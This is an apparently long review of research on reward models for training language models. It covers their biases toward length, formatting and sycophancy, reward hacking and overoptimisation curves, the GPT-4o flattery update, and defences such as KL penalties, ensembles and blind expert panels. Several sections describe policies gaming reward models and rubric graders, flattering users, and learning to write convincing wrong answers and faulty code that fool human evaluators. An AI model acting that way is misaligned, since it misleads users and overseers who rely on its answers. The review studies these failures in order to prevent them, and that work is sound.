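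*From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) found strong biases toward lists, links, bold text and emojis in human evaluators, GPT-4 and leading reward models. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' study, reward models favoured the more structured version of an answer 89.5% of the time, about as often as people did.

A subtler bias is for or against answers that sound like a particular language model. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues measured how much more likely each of ten language models was than the others to write a given text, and compared this with the text's score. The correlations averaged only about 0.1, but every reward model had some between 0.2 and 0.4 in size, positive or negative. A similar bias might help explain why the untrained judge of philosophical critiques overrated worthless ones written by language models.

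### Agreement with the user

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), the best-known early study of flattery, described pairs of answers using 23 features, such as whether an answer was truthful or matched the user's beliefs. A simple statistical model using only these features correctly predicted which answer people preferred in 71.3% of new pairs, compared with about 72% for a 52-billion-parameter preference model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, although people also rewarded truthfulness.

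For current reward models, the cleanest test leaves the answers alone and changes what the user says. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues selected questions that a reward model got right by itself, then added a suggested answer to the user's message:

| Reward model | Agreed with a wrong suggestion | Agreed with a right suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63% | 60% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% |
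| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | nearly 100% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 89% |

An ideal model would score 0% in the first column and 100% in the second. DeBERTa agreed with wrong suggestions about as often as with right ones, and even a correct suggestion made it abandon the right answer 40% of the time, so it seems as easily confused as it is sycophantic. AllenAI's model better fits the usual idea of sycophancy, since it followed correct suggestions nearly always and wrong ones more than half the time.

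These questions have right answers, and the suggestions were blunt. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) used freer responses, sampling 64 that agreed with a user's misconception and 64 that corrected it. Reward models favoured correction more often than not, but the agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts.

### Which biases come from the raters

Showing the same edited answers to people and to reward models helps separate their biases. If both score answers with lists higher, the model has probably learned a real human preference, though not necessarily a good one. If only the model scores answers with jargon higher, training has added a bias that people don't share. The method is imperfect because the people who judge the edited answers are usually not the people whose choices trained the model.

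By this test, flattery is largely a human bias, since people in Bharadwaj and colleagues' study chose the flattering version of an answer more often than the reward models did. Prolific found that a one-standard-deviation lead in flattery multiplied a chatbot's odds of winning by 1.33, or by 1.12 after adjusting for each chatbot's overall quality. The adjusted figure would raise an even chance of winning to about 53%. Because the raw figure is higher, a reward model trained on the raw votes could learn too large a bonus for flattery. Prolific attributes the difference to weak chatbots that flatter, but that would lower the raw figure, so the cause is unclear.

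Experts have biases too. Scientists, for example, tend to rate ideas like their own as more probable. Measuring agreement between raters won't necessarily reveal these biases. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) notes that people who work under the same conditions may develop the same bias, which quality control based on agreement does not remove. If every lawyer on a panel is tired and favors the memo that is easiest to skim, kappa will be high and the reward model will learn to score skimmable memos higher.

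### Values the model had before it saw any preferences

A reward model usually starts as a language model already trained on an enormous amount of text. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) show in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* that the reward model keeps some of the original model's leanings.

They give a reward model a question that calls for a one-word answer, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", and have it score every token in its vocabulary as a reply. In earlier work, they compared two reward models that one developer had trained on the same preference data. The one built on Google's Gemma scored variations of "Love" highest, while the one built on Meta's Llama scored variations of "Freedom" highest.

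The new study extended this to ten leading reward models and 54 versions of the question. It used lists of words that psychologists associate with agency, such as "success" and "skills", and with communion, such as "friends" and "relationships". Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. Both groups still had more communion words than agency words in their top ten, with averages of 3.67 and 2.33 for the Llama-based models and 5 and 0 for the Gemma-based models.

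The original language models showed the same difference in how likely they were to produce these words. To see whether preference training would remove it, the researchers trained small Llama and Gemma models on the same data with the same settings. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap narrowed until about a third of the way through training, then stopped closing. Mitigating the difference between Llama and Gemma took roughly 100,000 pairs or more, and even that did not close the gap between either of them and a third family, Qwen.

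Expert datasets are far smaller. The research-report project had 5,651 pairs, and the judge of philosophical critiques was trained on a few hundred ratings, so either model could easily have kept biases from its base model. It is less clear whether such biases affect scores for long arguments, because most of the evidence comes from one-word answers. The critique of forced relocation, which appeals to people's right to choose where they live, is worth checking for this effect. A developer could train two base models on the same expert ratings and have the experts review the critiques whose scores differ most.

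### When style is part of quality

A bias is simplest to remove when the rewarded feature is irrelevant to an answer's quality. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) calls a feature spurious if it makes no difference to an answer's expected quality once the question and the answer's other features are known. In mathematics, researchers can pad a correct answer and know that it is still correct. To find out whether padding changes the quality of a legal memo, they would need to know the true quality of both versions, which is what the reward model is meant to estimate.

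Length, clarity and confidence can all be partly relevant to the quality of reasoning. Suppose a reward model's scores for a firm's memos rise by 0.2 for every extra 100 words, with 0.15 due to the exceptions that longer memos cover and 0.05 due to padding. One memo scores 0.8 more than another and is 500 words longer because it covers an exception the other misses. Subtracting the whole effect of length lowers its score by 1.0 relative to the other, so the worse memo ends up 0.2 ahead. Subtracting only the effect of padding lowers it by 0.25, which leaves the better memo 0.55 ahead. Developers can estimate the total effect of length from the preference data, but not how much of it comes from padding.

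Agreement has the same problem, because it is sometimes the right response. If Alice has limited her claim to finite cases and says that an objection about infinite amounts of good therefore doesn't affect it, a good reply should agree. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) labels each user's claim for its validity, its stakes and how open the question is, to separate appropriate agreement from agreement with a claim that needs correcting. On a philosophical question, though, deciding whether a claim needs correcting may be as hard as judging the reply.

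### What the repairs achieved

#### Matched pairs

If the longer answer wins half the time, the average push on g in the toy example is zero, so counting words doesn't help the model. LitBench balanced its data this way, and in the study of Victorian law, making answers similar in length seemed to improve accuracy considerably. This method only corrects for features that someone thought to match.

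#### Counterfactual rewrites

Bharadwaj and colleagues took pairs of answers that both lacked an unwanted feature, such as jargon, and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer. They then trained reward models to keep preferring the other answer. Training against length, jargon and vagueness together, with 500 rewrites for each, reduced the models' preference for longer versions from 60.1% to 45.2%, and for jargon from 47.5% to about 23%. Scores on RewardBench fell by only about 0.9%.

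Disagreement with the human majority fell by 15 points for jargon but by less than 4 for length. The models chose the longer version less often but were hardly better at predicting when people preferred it. Treating flattery and list formatting separately slightly increased disagreement with people, apparently because the models hadn't overvalued either before, though the samples were too small to be sure. The design may also encourage overcorrection, since the added feature always appears in the losing answer. Adding it to both answers in some pairs would come closer to training the model to ignore it.

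#### Editing the model's internal numbers

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues edited the list of numbers from which a scalar reward model calculates an answer's score. They averaged these lists for padded answers and for concise ones, and took the difference as the direction that represents length. They then removed that component from every new answer:

h′ = h − (p · h) p

Here h is the list of numbers for an answer, and p is the direction, scaled to length 1. For DeBERTa, the method cut the correlation between length and score on a general benchmark from 0.611 to 0.067. For the newer models that penalised padding, it reduced the penalty. It also reduced the bias against hedging, and average accuracy on the benchmark fell by less than a point.

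Removing a single direction from the models' representations didn't work for flattery. Reducing agreement with wrong suggestions also reduced agreement with right ones, or caused other problems. The models seem to represent agreement and correctness in overlapping ways, so removing any single direction would also remove useful information.

#### Penalties and separate outputs

The simplest length penalty subtracts a fixed amount for every hundred tokens, which has the drawback shown by the two memos. Other designs give the reward model separate outputs for length and quality, so that developers can use only the quality score. A rubric-based reward makes such a separation easier to inspect. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) fitted such a reward to a language model's preferences and found a positive weight on sycophancy, even though the written principles guiding those preferences discouraged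 it. Because the weight was visible, the researchers could replace it with a penalty. This reduced, but did not eliminate, the effect of a user's stated opinion of a text on the assessment of it.

#### Whether the bias has gone or moved

Lamparth and colleagues argue that the usual tests can't show that a repair to a biased reward model worked. If developers estimate the linear effect of length on the score for a set of answers and subtract it, the remaining linear effect on that set will be zero by construction. The score may still depend on length for other kinds of answer, or depend more on confidence, which often goes with length. They surveyed 30 published repairs and found none that reported enough evidence to rule out these problems. They recommend measuring length, confidence and sycophancy together, along with correctness, on the answers that the repaired score would select.

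## Reward hacking: what happens when a model is trained to raise the score

Training a policy against a reward model usually improves the policy's answers at first, as it did with InstructGPT. If training continues long enough, though, the reward model's score often keeps rising after the answers stop improving, and sometimes while they get worse.

### Why the score and the quality come apart

Part of the explanation is that selection favours answers whose scores are too high. Suppose a language model drafts 100 critiques of utilitarianism, and a reward model's score for each is its true quality plus an error. Quality and error both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and they are unrelated. The highest of the 100 scores will be about 3.5 points above the mean on average, but only half of that lead will be quality. The rest will be error, because a draft is more likely to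 come first if the reward model happens to overrate it. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule:

expected quality = average quality + (score − average score) × V(quality) / (V(quality) + V(error))

V is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. If the errors had a standard deviation of 2, only a fifth of the winner's lead would come from quality.

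This effect makes the winner worse than its score suggests, but under these assumptions a higher score always means higher expected quality. Gao and colleagues saw quality fall, so something else must have been happening too.

They mainly blame the reward model's failures on unfamiliar answers. Suppose a reward model trains on memos of 500 to 1,500 words, and the longer ones are usually better. The data doesn't show whether a 5,000-word memo is better still. If the score keeps rising with length, the policy will learn to write 5,000-word memos, and the reward model will be scoring documents unlike any that a lawyer judged. Reward models can do badly on new material even before a policy is trained against them. For instance, the one trained on Reddit votes was only slightly better than chance at predicting which machine-written stories readers would prefer.

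Best-of-n can only pick from answers that the starting model would have written. Reinforcement learning changes the policy after every batch, so an answer that the starting model gave once in 10,000 attempts can become the policy's usual answer. If some habit raises the score, such as ending every critique with a confident summary, training makes that habit more common, even if the policy has no information about the reward model.

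### The curves of 2022

Gao and colleagues measured how quality changes as optimisation goes on. They tracked the policy's KL divergence, which measures how far its answers have moved from those of the starting model:

KL = average of log(P(answer | trained policy) / P(answer | starting model))

The average is over answers from the trained policy, and with natural logarithms the unit is the nat. A KL of 4 nats means that, as a geometric average, the policy is about 55 times as likely as the starting model to write the answers it now writes (e⁴ ≈ 55). For best-of-n, the KL depends only on the number of drafts:

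KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

Writing d for the square root of the KL, they found that these formulas fitted the change in quality well:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

R is the gain in quality over the starting model. The constant α reflects how quickly quality rises at first, and β reflects how strongly overoptimisation then lowers it. Their values depend on the method, and some also depend on the reward model.

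With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the slope of the best-of-n curve is 1 − 0.5d, so quality peaks at d = 2. That is a KL divergence of 4 nats, which best-of-n reaches with about 148 drafts.

| Drafts | KL (nats) | d | Gain in quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 148 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
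| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Choosing the highest-scoring of 16 drafts achieves 90% of the largest possible gain in quality. Choosing from 60,000 is hardly better than choosing from four, and choosing from about 24 million brings quality back to where it started. On these numbers, overoptimisation is a small risk for a law firm that picks the best of 16 memos.

For reinforcement learning, the peak is at log d = α/β − 1. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, that is d = 2.7, or a KL of 7.4 nats. These KL values aren't comparable with those for best-of-n, because reinforcement learning uses far more KL to achieve the same improvement. The formula also can't be right for very small d, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

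Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 drafts, then found that it accurately predicted the results of an experiment with up to 60,000. They also found that larger reward models and more data raised the peak. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, their reward models were barely better than chance. That threshold probably doesn't apply to today's much stronger base models, since a few hundred ratings were enough to improve the judge of philosophical critiques. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that the 2022 work gave no explicit law for the effect of more preference data. A developer therefore can't use these curves to calculate how many expert judgements would make a given amount of training safe.

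The main limitation is that no person judged the quality. Human judgements would have cost too much, so Gao and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the "gold" standard. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, and they used 90% of these to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. The curves therefore show what happens when a policy optimises an imperfect copy of a known standard. They don't measure any gap between that standard and what people want, which may be the larger problem on a subjective question.

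The problem also occurs in direct methods, which train the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula fits these methods too, with quality measured by GPT-4's verdicts. Correcting for length did not prevent the decline in quality and may have made it worse.

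### Generative judges

Several developers have since replaced scalar reward models with generative ones. According to *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), the policy in DeepSeek-V4 judges its own answers using rubrics, while Kimi K3 uses a judge that writes a rubric and ranks answers in a tournament. A judge that reads an answer carefully should be harder to exploit than one that outputs a single number, but the evidence so far is mixed.

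In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) tested this on short stories. They trained a 32-billion-parameter gold judge on the Reddit votes from LitBench, and it matched 79% of the votes on new pairs. They used its labels on further pairs of stories to train smaller judges, some of which gave only a verdict while others reasoned first. They then trained policies against the smaller judges. The policy wrote two stories for each prompt, the judge picked one, and training made the winner more likely relative to the loser.

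The reasoning judges were more accurate than the verdict-only judges on fixed pairs of stories at every size. Yet in seven of eight matched comparisons, the verdict-only judges produced the policy with the higher peak rating from the gold judge. Extra training raised one reasoning judge's agreement with the gold labels from 79.2% to 82.3%, but the earlier version trained the better policy.

One run showed clear overoptimisation. The researchers rated policies on the Elo scale, which turns wins and losses into a rating. A policy trained against a reasoning judge rose to 803 and then fell to 501. On the usual Elo scale, the gold judge would prefer the policy at its peak to the final version about 85% of the time. The final version was also slightly worse than a policy trained against the same base model without any training as a judge, which had reached 542.

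A policy could earn high ratings while repeating itself. In one of the more successful runs with a verdict-only judge, 94% of the stories from the policy at its peak had the same opening line. A judge comparing two stories for one prompt can't see repetition across prompts, though anyone who read ten of the stories would notice it. Similarly, a policy trained to critique arguments might learn one good general objection and raise it against every position.

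The comparison between the two kinds of judge is weaker evidence than the seven-out-of-eight result suggests. The judges differed in how they were trained as well as in whether they reasoned, so reasoning may not have caused the difference in results. The gold judge was a verdict-only model from the same family as the smaller judges, so it may have favored the same qualities as the verdict-only ones. Another model compared the resulting stories and chose those from policies trained with verdict-only judges in 42 of 80 cases, which is consistent with no difference. The safer conclusion is that a judge's accuracy on a fixed test is a poor guide to how well it will train a policy, as the checklist experiments also suggested.

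A policy can exploit a judge without producing strange answers. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) trained policies on school mathematics with untrained language models as judges, and found the judges easy to exploit. The answers that exploited them were ordinary wrong solutions, which a developer looking only for bizarre text would have missed.

### Rubrics

A rubric can fail because the model applying it makes mistakes or because the rubric leaves something out. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) measures these failures separately, using medical and scientific questions.

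The researchers trained a policy with 7 billion parameters against either a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three leading models that were not used in training marked the same answers against the same rubrics. At regular checkpoints, the researchers calculated the share of criteria newly satisfied according to the training grader that all three models rejected, weighted by each criterion's importance.

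| | Weak grader | Strong grader |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training, medicine | 82.9% | 92.1% |
| Agreement with the panel before training, science | 75.8% | 92.1% |
| New credits the panel rejected, medicine | rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| New credits the panel rejected, science | rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |
| HealthBench score of the medical policy | peaked at 0.293, then lost a quarter of its gain | reached 0.316 at the end |

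By the end of training with the weak grader, the policy was mostly learning how to get credit it didn't deserve. It kept exploiting the kinds of cases that made up the grader's 17% disagreement rate, even though 83% agreement might look adequate for marking finished answers.

The wrongly credited criteria fell into three groups of similar size. In the first, the answer met only part of a criterion, as when a memo states a deadline but not the rule that sets it. In the second, the grader credited a point the answer only implied. In the third, the grader accepted something related to the topic instead of the specific claim required. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds flattery, self-praise and excessive length to the ways policies exploit rubric graders.

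A better grader didn't solve the second problem. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare the original model with the medical policy trained using the strong grader. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when using the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when judging without them. On a seven-point scale, completeness improved by 1.07, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

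The design of the rubrics probably explains this. About 90% of their weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% rewarded it for being correct or avoiding something undesirable. During training, the share of criteria that answers satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for the first kind and fell from 51.6% to 49.6% for the second. It is much easier to list what a good answer should mention than all the ways it could mislead. Legal rubrics may have the same weakness, since most of the criteria that matched an intended quality in the lawyers' experiment concerned completeness.

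The panel consisted of models, so this doesn't prove that doctors would prefer the original answers. Asking the judges about conciseness may also have made them more critical of long answers. These limitations are less likely to explain the loss of factual correctness.

### When the human evaluators are fooled too

Besides exploiting the reward model, the policy could learn to write answers that people wrongly approve of. This would be worse, because asking people to check the answers wouldn't reveal the problem.

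*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this on two tasks with known answers. In one, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and wrote an argument for its choice. The researchers trained it against either a general reward model, based on users' votes between chatbots, or one trained on people's evaluations of arguments for this task. In the other, a model wrote programs. The researchers had too little human data to train a reward model for this task, so they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests, which imitated how people in a pilot study had checked code.

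Evaluators then judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes for each question. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes for each program and could write and run their own tests. Each evaluator saw a question only once and earned more for correct judgements.

| | Questions, general reward model | Questions, task-specific reward model | Programs |
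|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval, percentage points | +9.4 | +6.0 | +14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs approved | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three experiments. With the task-specific reward model, evaluators did worse than chance. They spent at least as long on outputs from after training as on those from before, so they hadn't become careless. The trained model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less when defending a wrong answer. Its faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote.

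#### A dispute over the experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in that paper's code. During training, it cut the passages so short that about 86–88% of the questions became unanswerable, so the policy couldn't learn to find the correct answers. The reward models weren't given the passages, so they could reward an argument only for sounding right.

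They repeated the experiment with the general reward model, this time giving both models the full passages, using a newer language model and having it reason before it answered. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward hacking disappeared. When they used the newer model but still cut the passages short, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the score rose. They did not repeat the human evaluation or correct the other two experiments, although they found that the code had also cut short about 30% of the programming problems.

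*Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong, includes a reply from Wen's team. They argue that many companies shorten texts in this way, and that withholding the passage imitates real evaluators, who don't have time to check long documents. The second argument is reasonable for the reward model, but it doesn't justify training a policy on questions it can't answer. The original paper also presents its setup as standard practice without mentioning the cuts.

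The human results are still informative about what happens when training can reward only how convincing an answer sounds. They are poor evidence that ordinary training usually has this effect, and they probably overstate its size.

#### What this means without an answer key

Wen and colleagues could measure the problem only because they knew which answers were right. Without an answer key, they would have seen approval rise by 6 to 14 points and would probably have reported an improvement. A developer who trains a policy to write philosophical critiques has no answer key. If experts approve of more critiques after training, the critiques may be better, or their mistakes may be harder to spot.

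A policy criticising an argument can see the whole argument, unlike the policy in Wen's flawed experiment, so it can raise its score by finding better objections. But time pressure on subjective questions could be worse than in that experiment, because the lawyers who compared memos typically spent less time on each pair than Wen's readers had for one question.

The best available check is to look at the parts of an answer that can be marked right or wrong. If approval of a policy's memos rises during training but the share of accurate citations and valid inferences doesn't, the gain is suspect. It is important to use errors that the policy makes itself, because Wen and colleagues found that a method that detects deliberately implanted bad behaviour almost perfectly did little better than chance on their trained models' errors. An expert who catches every mistake a colleague has planted might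 also miss the ones that survive training.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case in a commercial product began on 24 April 2025, when OpenAI started releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

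OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals at once, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

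Suppose, for example, that a candid answer scores 1.0 on the primary signal and 0.2 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight, the candid answer scores higher overall, 0.84 to 0.66. If the two signals have equal weight, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.75 to 0.60. Changing only the weights therefore reverses which answer training pushes the policy toward.

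Before release, standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process. The company released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

The user trial was a weak check because it measured some of the same things as the training. Its metrics included thumbs-up ratings and preferences between answers, so a model that had learned to win approval by flattery would do well on both. The expert testers' impressions were vaguer but more independent. OpenAI also said in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

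This is the company's early assessment of its own mistake, and it includes no figures. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, and OpenAI says ChatGPT's memory of past conversations made sycophancy worse in some cases. It is therefore unknown how much of the problem came from the thumbs-up data. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy and to let concerns about behaviour block a release, even when user metrics look good.

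### Defences

#### A KL penalty

The usual defence is to subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

objective = average score − λ × KL

A larger λ keeps the policy closer to answers like those the reward model trained on. But in experiments by Gao and colleagues, the penalty didn't improve quality at any given KL. It only made the policy stop changing sooner, much like ending training early. They warn that this result may depend on their settings.

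A penalty that is too strong also prevents real gains. Raychev and colleagues varied the strength of a similar restraint over a fifty-fold range. In the data they could match to KL values, the gold judge's peak rating of the policy was 357 under the strongest restraint and 1,122 under the weakest. The right strength depends on how far the reward model can be trusted, which the developer doesn't know.

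A KL penalty can fail completely if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that enormous errors are rare but much more common than a bell curve would predict. Suppose the penalty is 1 point of score per nat, and the starting model writes a certain kind of worthless answer once in a million attempts. If errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, an error that rare adds about 4.8 points to the score. Raising the share of these answers to 10% increases the policy's average score by 0.48 points but incurs a penalty of 1.06 points (for 1.06 nats), so the penalty prevents it.

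Now suppose that the chance of an error larger than x is 1/x³. A one-in-a-million error adds 100 points, so the same change raises the average score by 10 with the same KL of 1.06 nats. A one-in-a-billion error adds 1,000 points. If 1% of answers have an error that large, the average also rises by 10, but the KL is 0.15 nats. Rarer errors can produce the same gain with a smaller KL, so a larger penalty shifts the policy toward rarer errors. The average score can become very high while the KL stays low and the answers get no better.

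It is unclear whether reward models for expert work have errors like these, but limiting the reward helps either way. Rubric totals have a maximum, and the judge in *Writing-Zero* gave only 1 or −1, so no single answer could earn an enormous reward. But under such limits, very good answers may earn no more than good ones.

#### Ensembles

An ensemble is a group of reward models that score the same answer. A cautious developer uses the lowest score, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement among the models. If three models give one critique 2.1, 2.0 and 1.9, and another 3.6, 2.7 and 0.6, the second has the higher average, but a cautious developer would rank the first higher. Developers hope that an answer that exploits a quirk in one model won't also score well on the others.

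*Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), a survey, recommends ensembles as a practical way to reduce overoptimisation, while *Calibrated Decision Rewards* describes them as imperfect. Ensembles are limited because reward models tend to make the same mistakes. Averaging the scores of five models reduces the variance of the error by 80% if their errors are uncorrelated, but by only 16% if the errors have a correlation of 0.8.

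Shared mistakes seem likely in practice. Mahmoud and colleagues found that their weak grader wrongly gave credit about seven times as often as the strong one, but that the mix of mistakes was nearly identical. Models trained on the same expert judgements will also share any bias in those judgements. Using different base models should help with biases inherited from pretraining, such as those that make Llama and Gemma differ over freedom and love, but it can't correct a bias that all the experts share, such as a preference for longer memos.

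#### Fresh comparisons

If reward models fail on unfamiliar answers, an obvious remedy is to have experts judge the policy's current answers and then retrain the reward model. Gao and colleagues worked out what this might achieve for reinforcement learning. If the same total distance d is split into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, the formula becomes:

R = d(α − β log d + β log k)

The extra gain is βd log k. With β = 0.5 and d = 2.7, going from one round to two adds 0.94 to quality, from two to three adds 0.55, and from nine to ten adds only 0.14. This assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up, neither of which they tested. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, also reports that retraining on new human feedback slows overoptimisation but helps less each time.

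Training needs new judgements as well as new answers. Raychev and colleagues' policies wrote new stories throughout training, but the judges stayed fixed, and some of the policies still got worse. For rubrics, this means adding criteria when the policy finds a new way to score well, as the method of eliciting rubrics online does.

Expert time is the main constraint. If a philosopher needs ten minutes to rate a critique, the 300 new ratings needed for each round take 50 hours. New ratings also can't correct a mistake the experts keep making, and they may reflect a change in the experts' standard.

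#### Early stopping with independent experts

The developer can also stop training when quality peaks, but can't tell from the training score when that is. With Mahmoud and colleagues' weak grader, the score was still at or near its highest at the end of training, while the panel's marks had peaked much earlier.

They also tested a signal that needs no panel. The policy writes answers with the rubric in its instructions, and the researchers measure how much less likely it would be to write them without the rubric. This gap narrows as the policy absorbs the rubric. In all four main runs, it was narrowest within 100 training steps of the point where the panel's marks peaked. But those marks were also based on the rubric, and they kept rising for the medical policy trained with the strong grader, even though the same panel preferred the original model's answers when it judged without the rubric.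 A stopping rule for subjective work therefore needs judges who assess the whole answer.

Experts who had no part in training could do this with a blind test. A workable version, which borrows several precautions from Wen and colleagues, would go as follows:

1. Before training, set aside 200 questions and recruit ten experts who labelled none of the training data. Don't show them the training rubric or any scores.
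2. Save the policy at four points during training. For each question, pair each saved version's answer with the starting model's answer.
3. Put the answers in a common layout, randomise their order and hide which model wrote them. Share out the pairs so that no expert sees the same question twice.
4. Give the experts enough time to check claims. Have them write down the most serious error in each answer before they choose the better one.
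5. Decide in advance to keep the version with the highest win rate, unless serious errors have become more common.
6. Test that version again on new questions with different experts.

This comes to 800 comparisons. If each comparison takes ten minutes, each expert would work for a little over 13 hours. Each version's win rate would have a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, so the test could detect a large decline but not a small one. The final step matters because the highest of four noisy win rates tends to be too high, for the same reason that the highest-scoring draft tends to be overrated.

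The experts should also judge a batch of the policy's answers together, since comparing one pair at a time wouldn't reveal whether nearly all of them begin with the same line. Some questions should have checkable answers, to show whether the experts accept more of the policy's wrong answers as training goes on. If they do, a rising win rate is no longer a reason to continue training.

The panel has to stay independent. If the developer keeps adjusting the training until the panel approves, the panel becomes another reward signal, and the policy may exploit its blind spots as well. The project that built the judge of philosophical critiques has not yet trained a policy against that judge, so it could set up a panel like this first.

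## Preference drift: when the human standard changes

A reward model learns from judgements that experts made at particular times. If the experts' standard later changes, the scores will still reflect the old one. Suppose a panel of lawyers favoured cautious memos last year and favours bolder ones today. There are several possible explanations:

- Each lawyer may have worked out what she wants from a memo by reading more of them.
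- The whole profession may have changed, for instance because a court ruling made bold arguments more likely to succeed.
- The lawyers may have got used to bold memos because the policy kept writing them.

"Preference drift" can refer to any of these, but each calls for a different response. If the lawyers have learned what they want, they should redo their early comparisons. If a ruling changed the profession, the early comparisons were right at the time but are now out of date. If the policy changed the lawyers' taste, the early comparisons may be more trustworthy than the later ones.

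### Criteria that change during grading

A grader's criteria can change within an hour. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, watched nine software practitioners use a tool that builds automatic checks for a language model's outputs. Most worked with a model that extracted the names of people, companies and other entities from 100 tweets. The practitioners marked outputs as good or bad, and the tool used these grades to choose between possible checks.

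The participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they discovered their criteria by grading. Some wanted to add a criterion when they saw a new kind of bad output, and some also reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two began by failing any output that included something other than a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only that most of the entities be proper nouns. Several participants changed earlier grades.

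One participant twice gave a bad grade to an output they didn't think was bad, to be consistent with their previous grades. Labels produced this way would look stable but record a standard the grader no longer held.

Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would have settled the criteria, because the criteria depended on which outputs people saw. This seems plausible for expert work. A philosopher who has never read a critique that succeeds by quietly redefining a term may have no view on how heavily to penalise it. If a policy starts producing such critiques, she will have to decide. But the sessions lasted only 45 to 75 minutes, and the researchers didn't count how many grades changed, so the study is weak evidence that criteria never settle. One participant suggested making everyone look at 20 examples before choosing criteria. That would be an easy precaution for experts too, as would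 having them revisit their first ratings at the end.

### Telling drift from noise

People also contradict themselves when their standard hasn't changed, because they are tired or find two answers about equally good. Measuring drift therefore takes at least two retests, one soon after the original judgement and one much later.

Suppose a judge repeats 85% of her choices after a week and 78% after six months. Her standard probably didn't change much in a week, so most of the 15% she reversed is noise. The additional seven points of reversals at six months may be drift.

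Her real preference may have changed on more than 7% of pairs, because noise hides some of the changes. If noise is equally strong on every pair, she will repeat a choice 85% of the time when her preference is the same and 15% of the time when it has reversed. If d is the share of pairs on which it has reversed:

0.85 × (1 − d) + 0.15 × d = 0.78

Solving this gives a d of 0.10, or one pair in ten.

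The seven-point gap could also be due to chance. With 100 different pairs at each interval, it has a margin of error of about 11 points. Detecting a real gap of this size 80% of the time would take about 480 pairs at each interval. Ten judges could share them, but the result would measure only their average drift. If the judge remembers some of last week's choices, the 85% will also be too high and the drift will look larger than it is.

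If the judge's changes are only noise, she should switch from the longer memo to the shorter one about as often as she switches the other way. If she switches to the shorter memo 24 times and to the longer one 6 times, her taste in length has probably changed.

#### What the retests found

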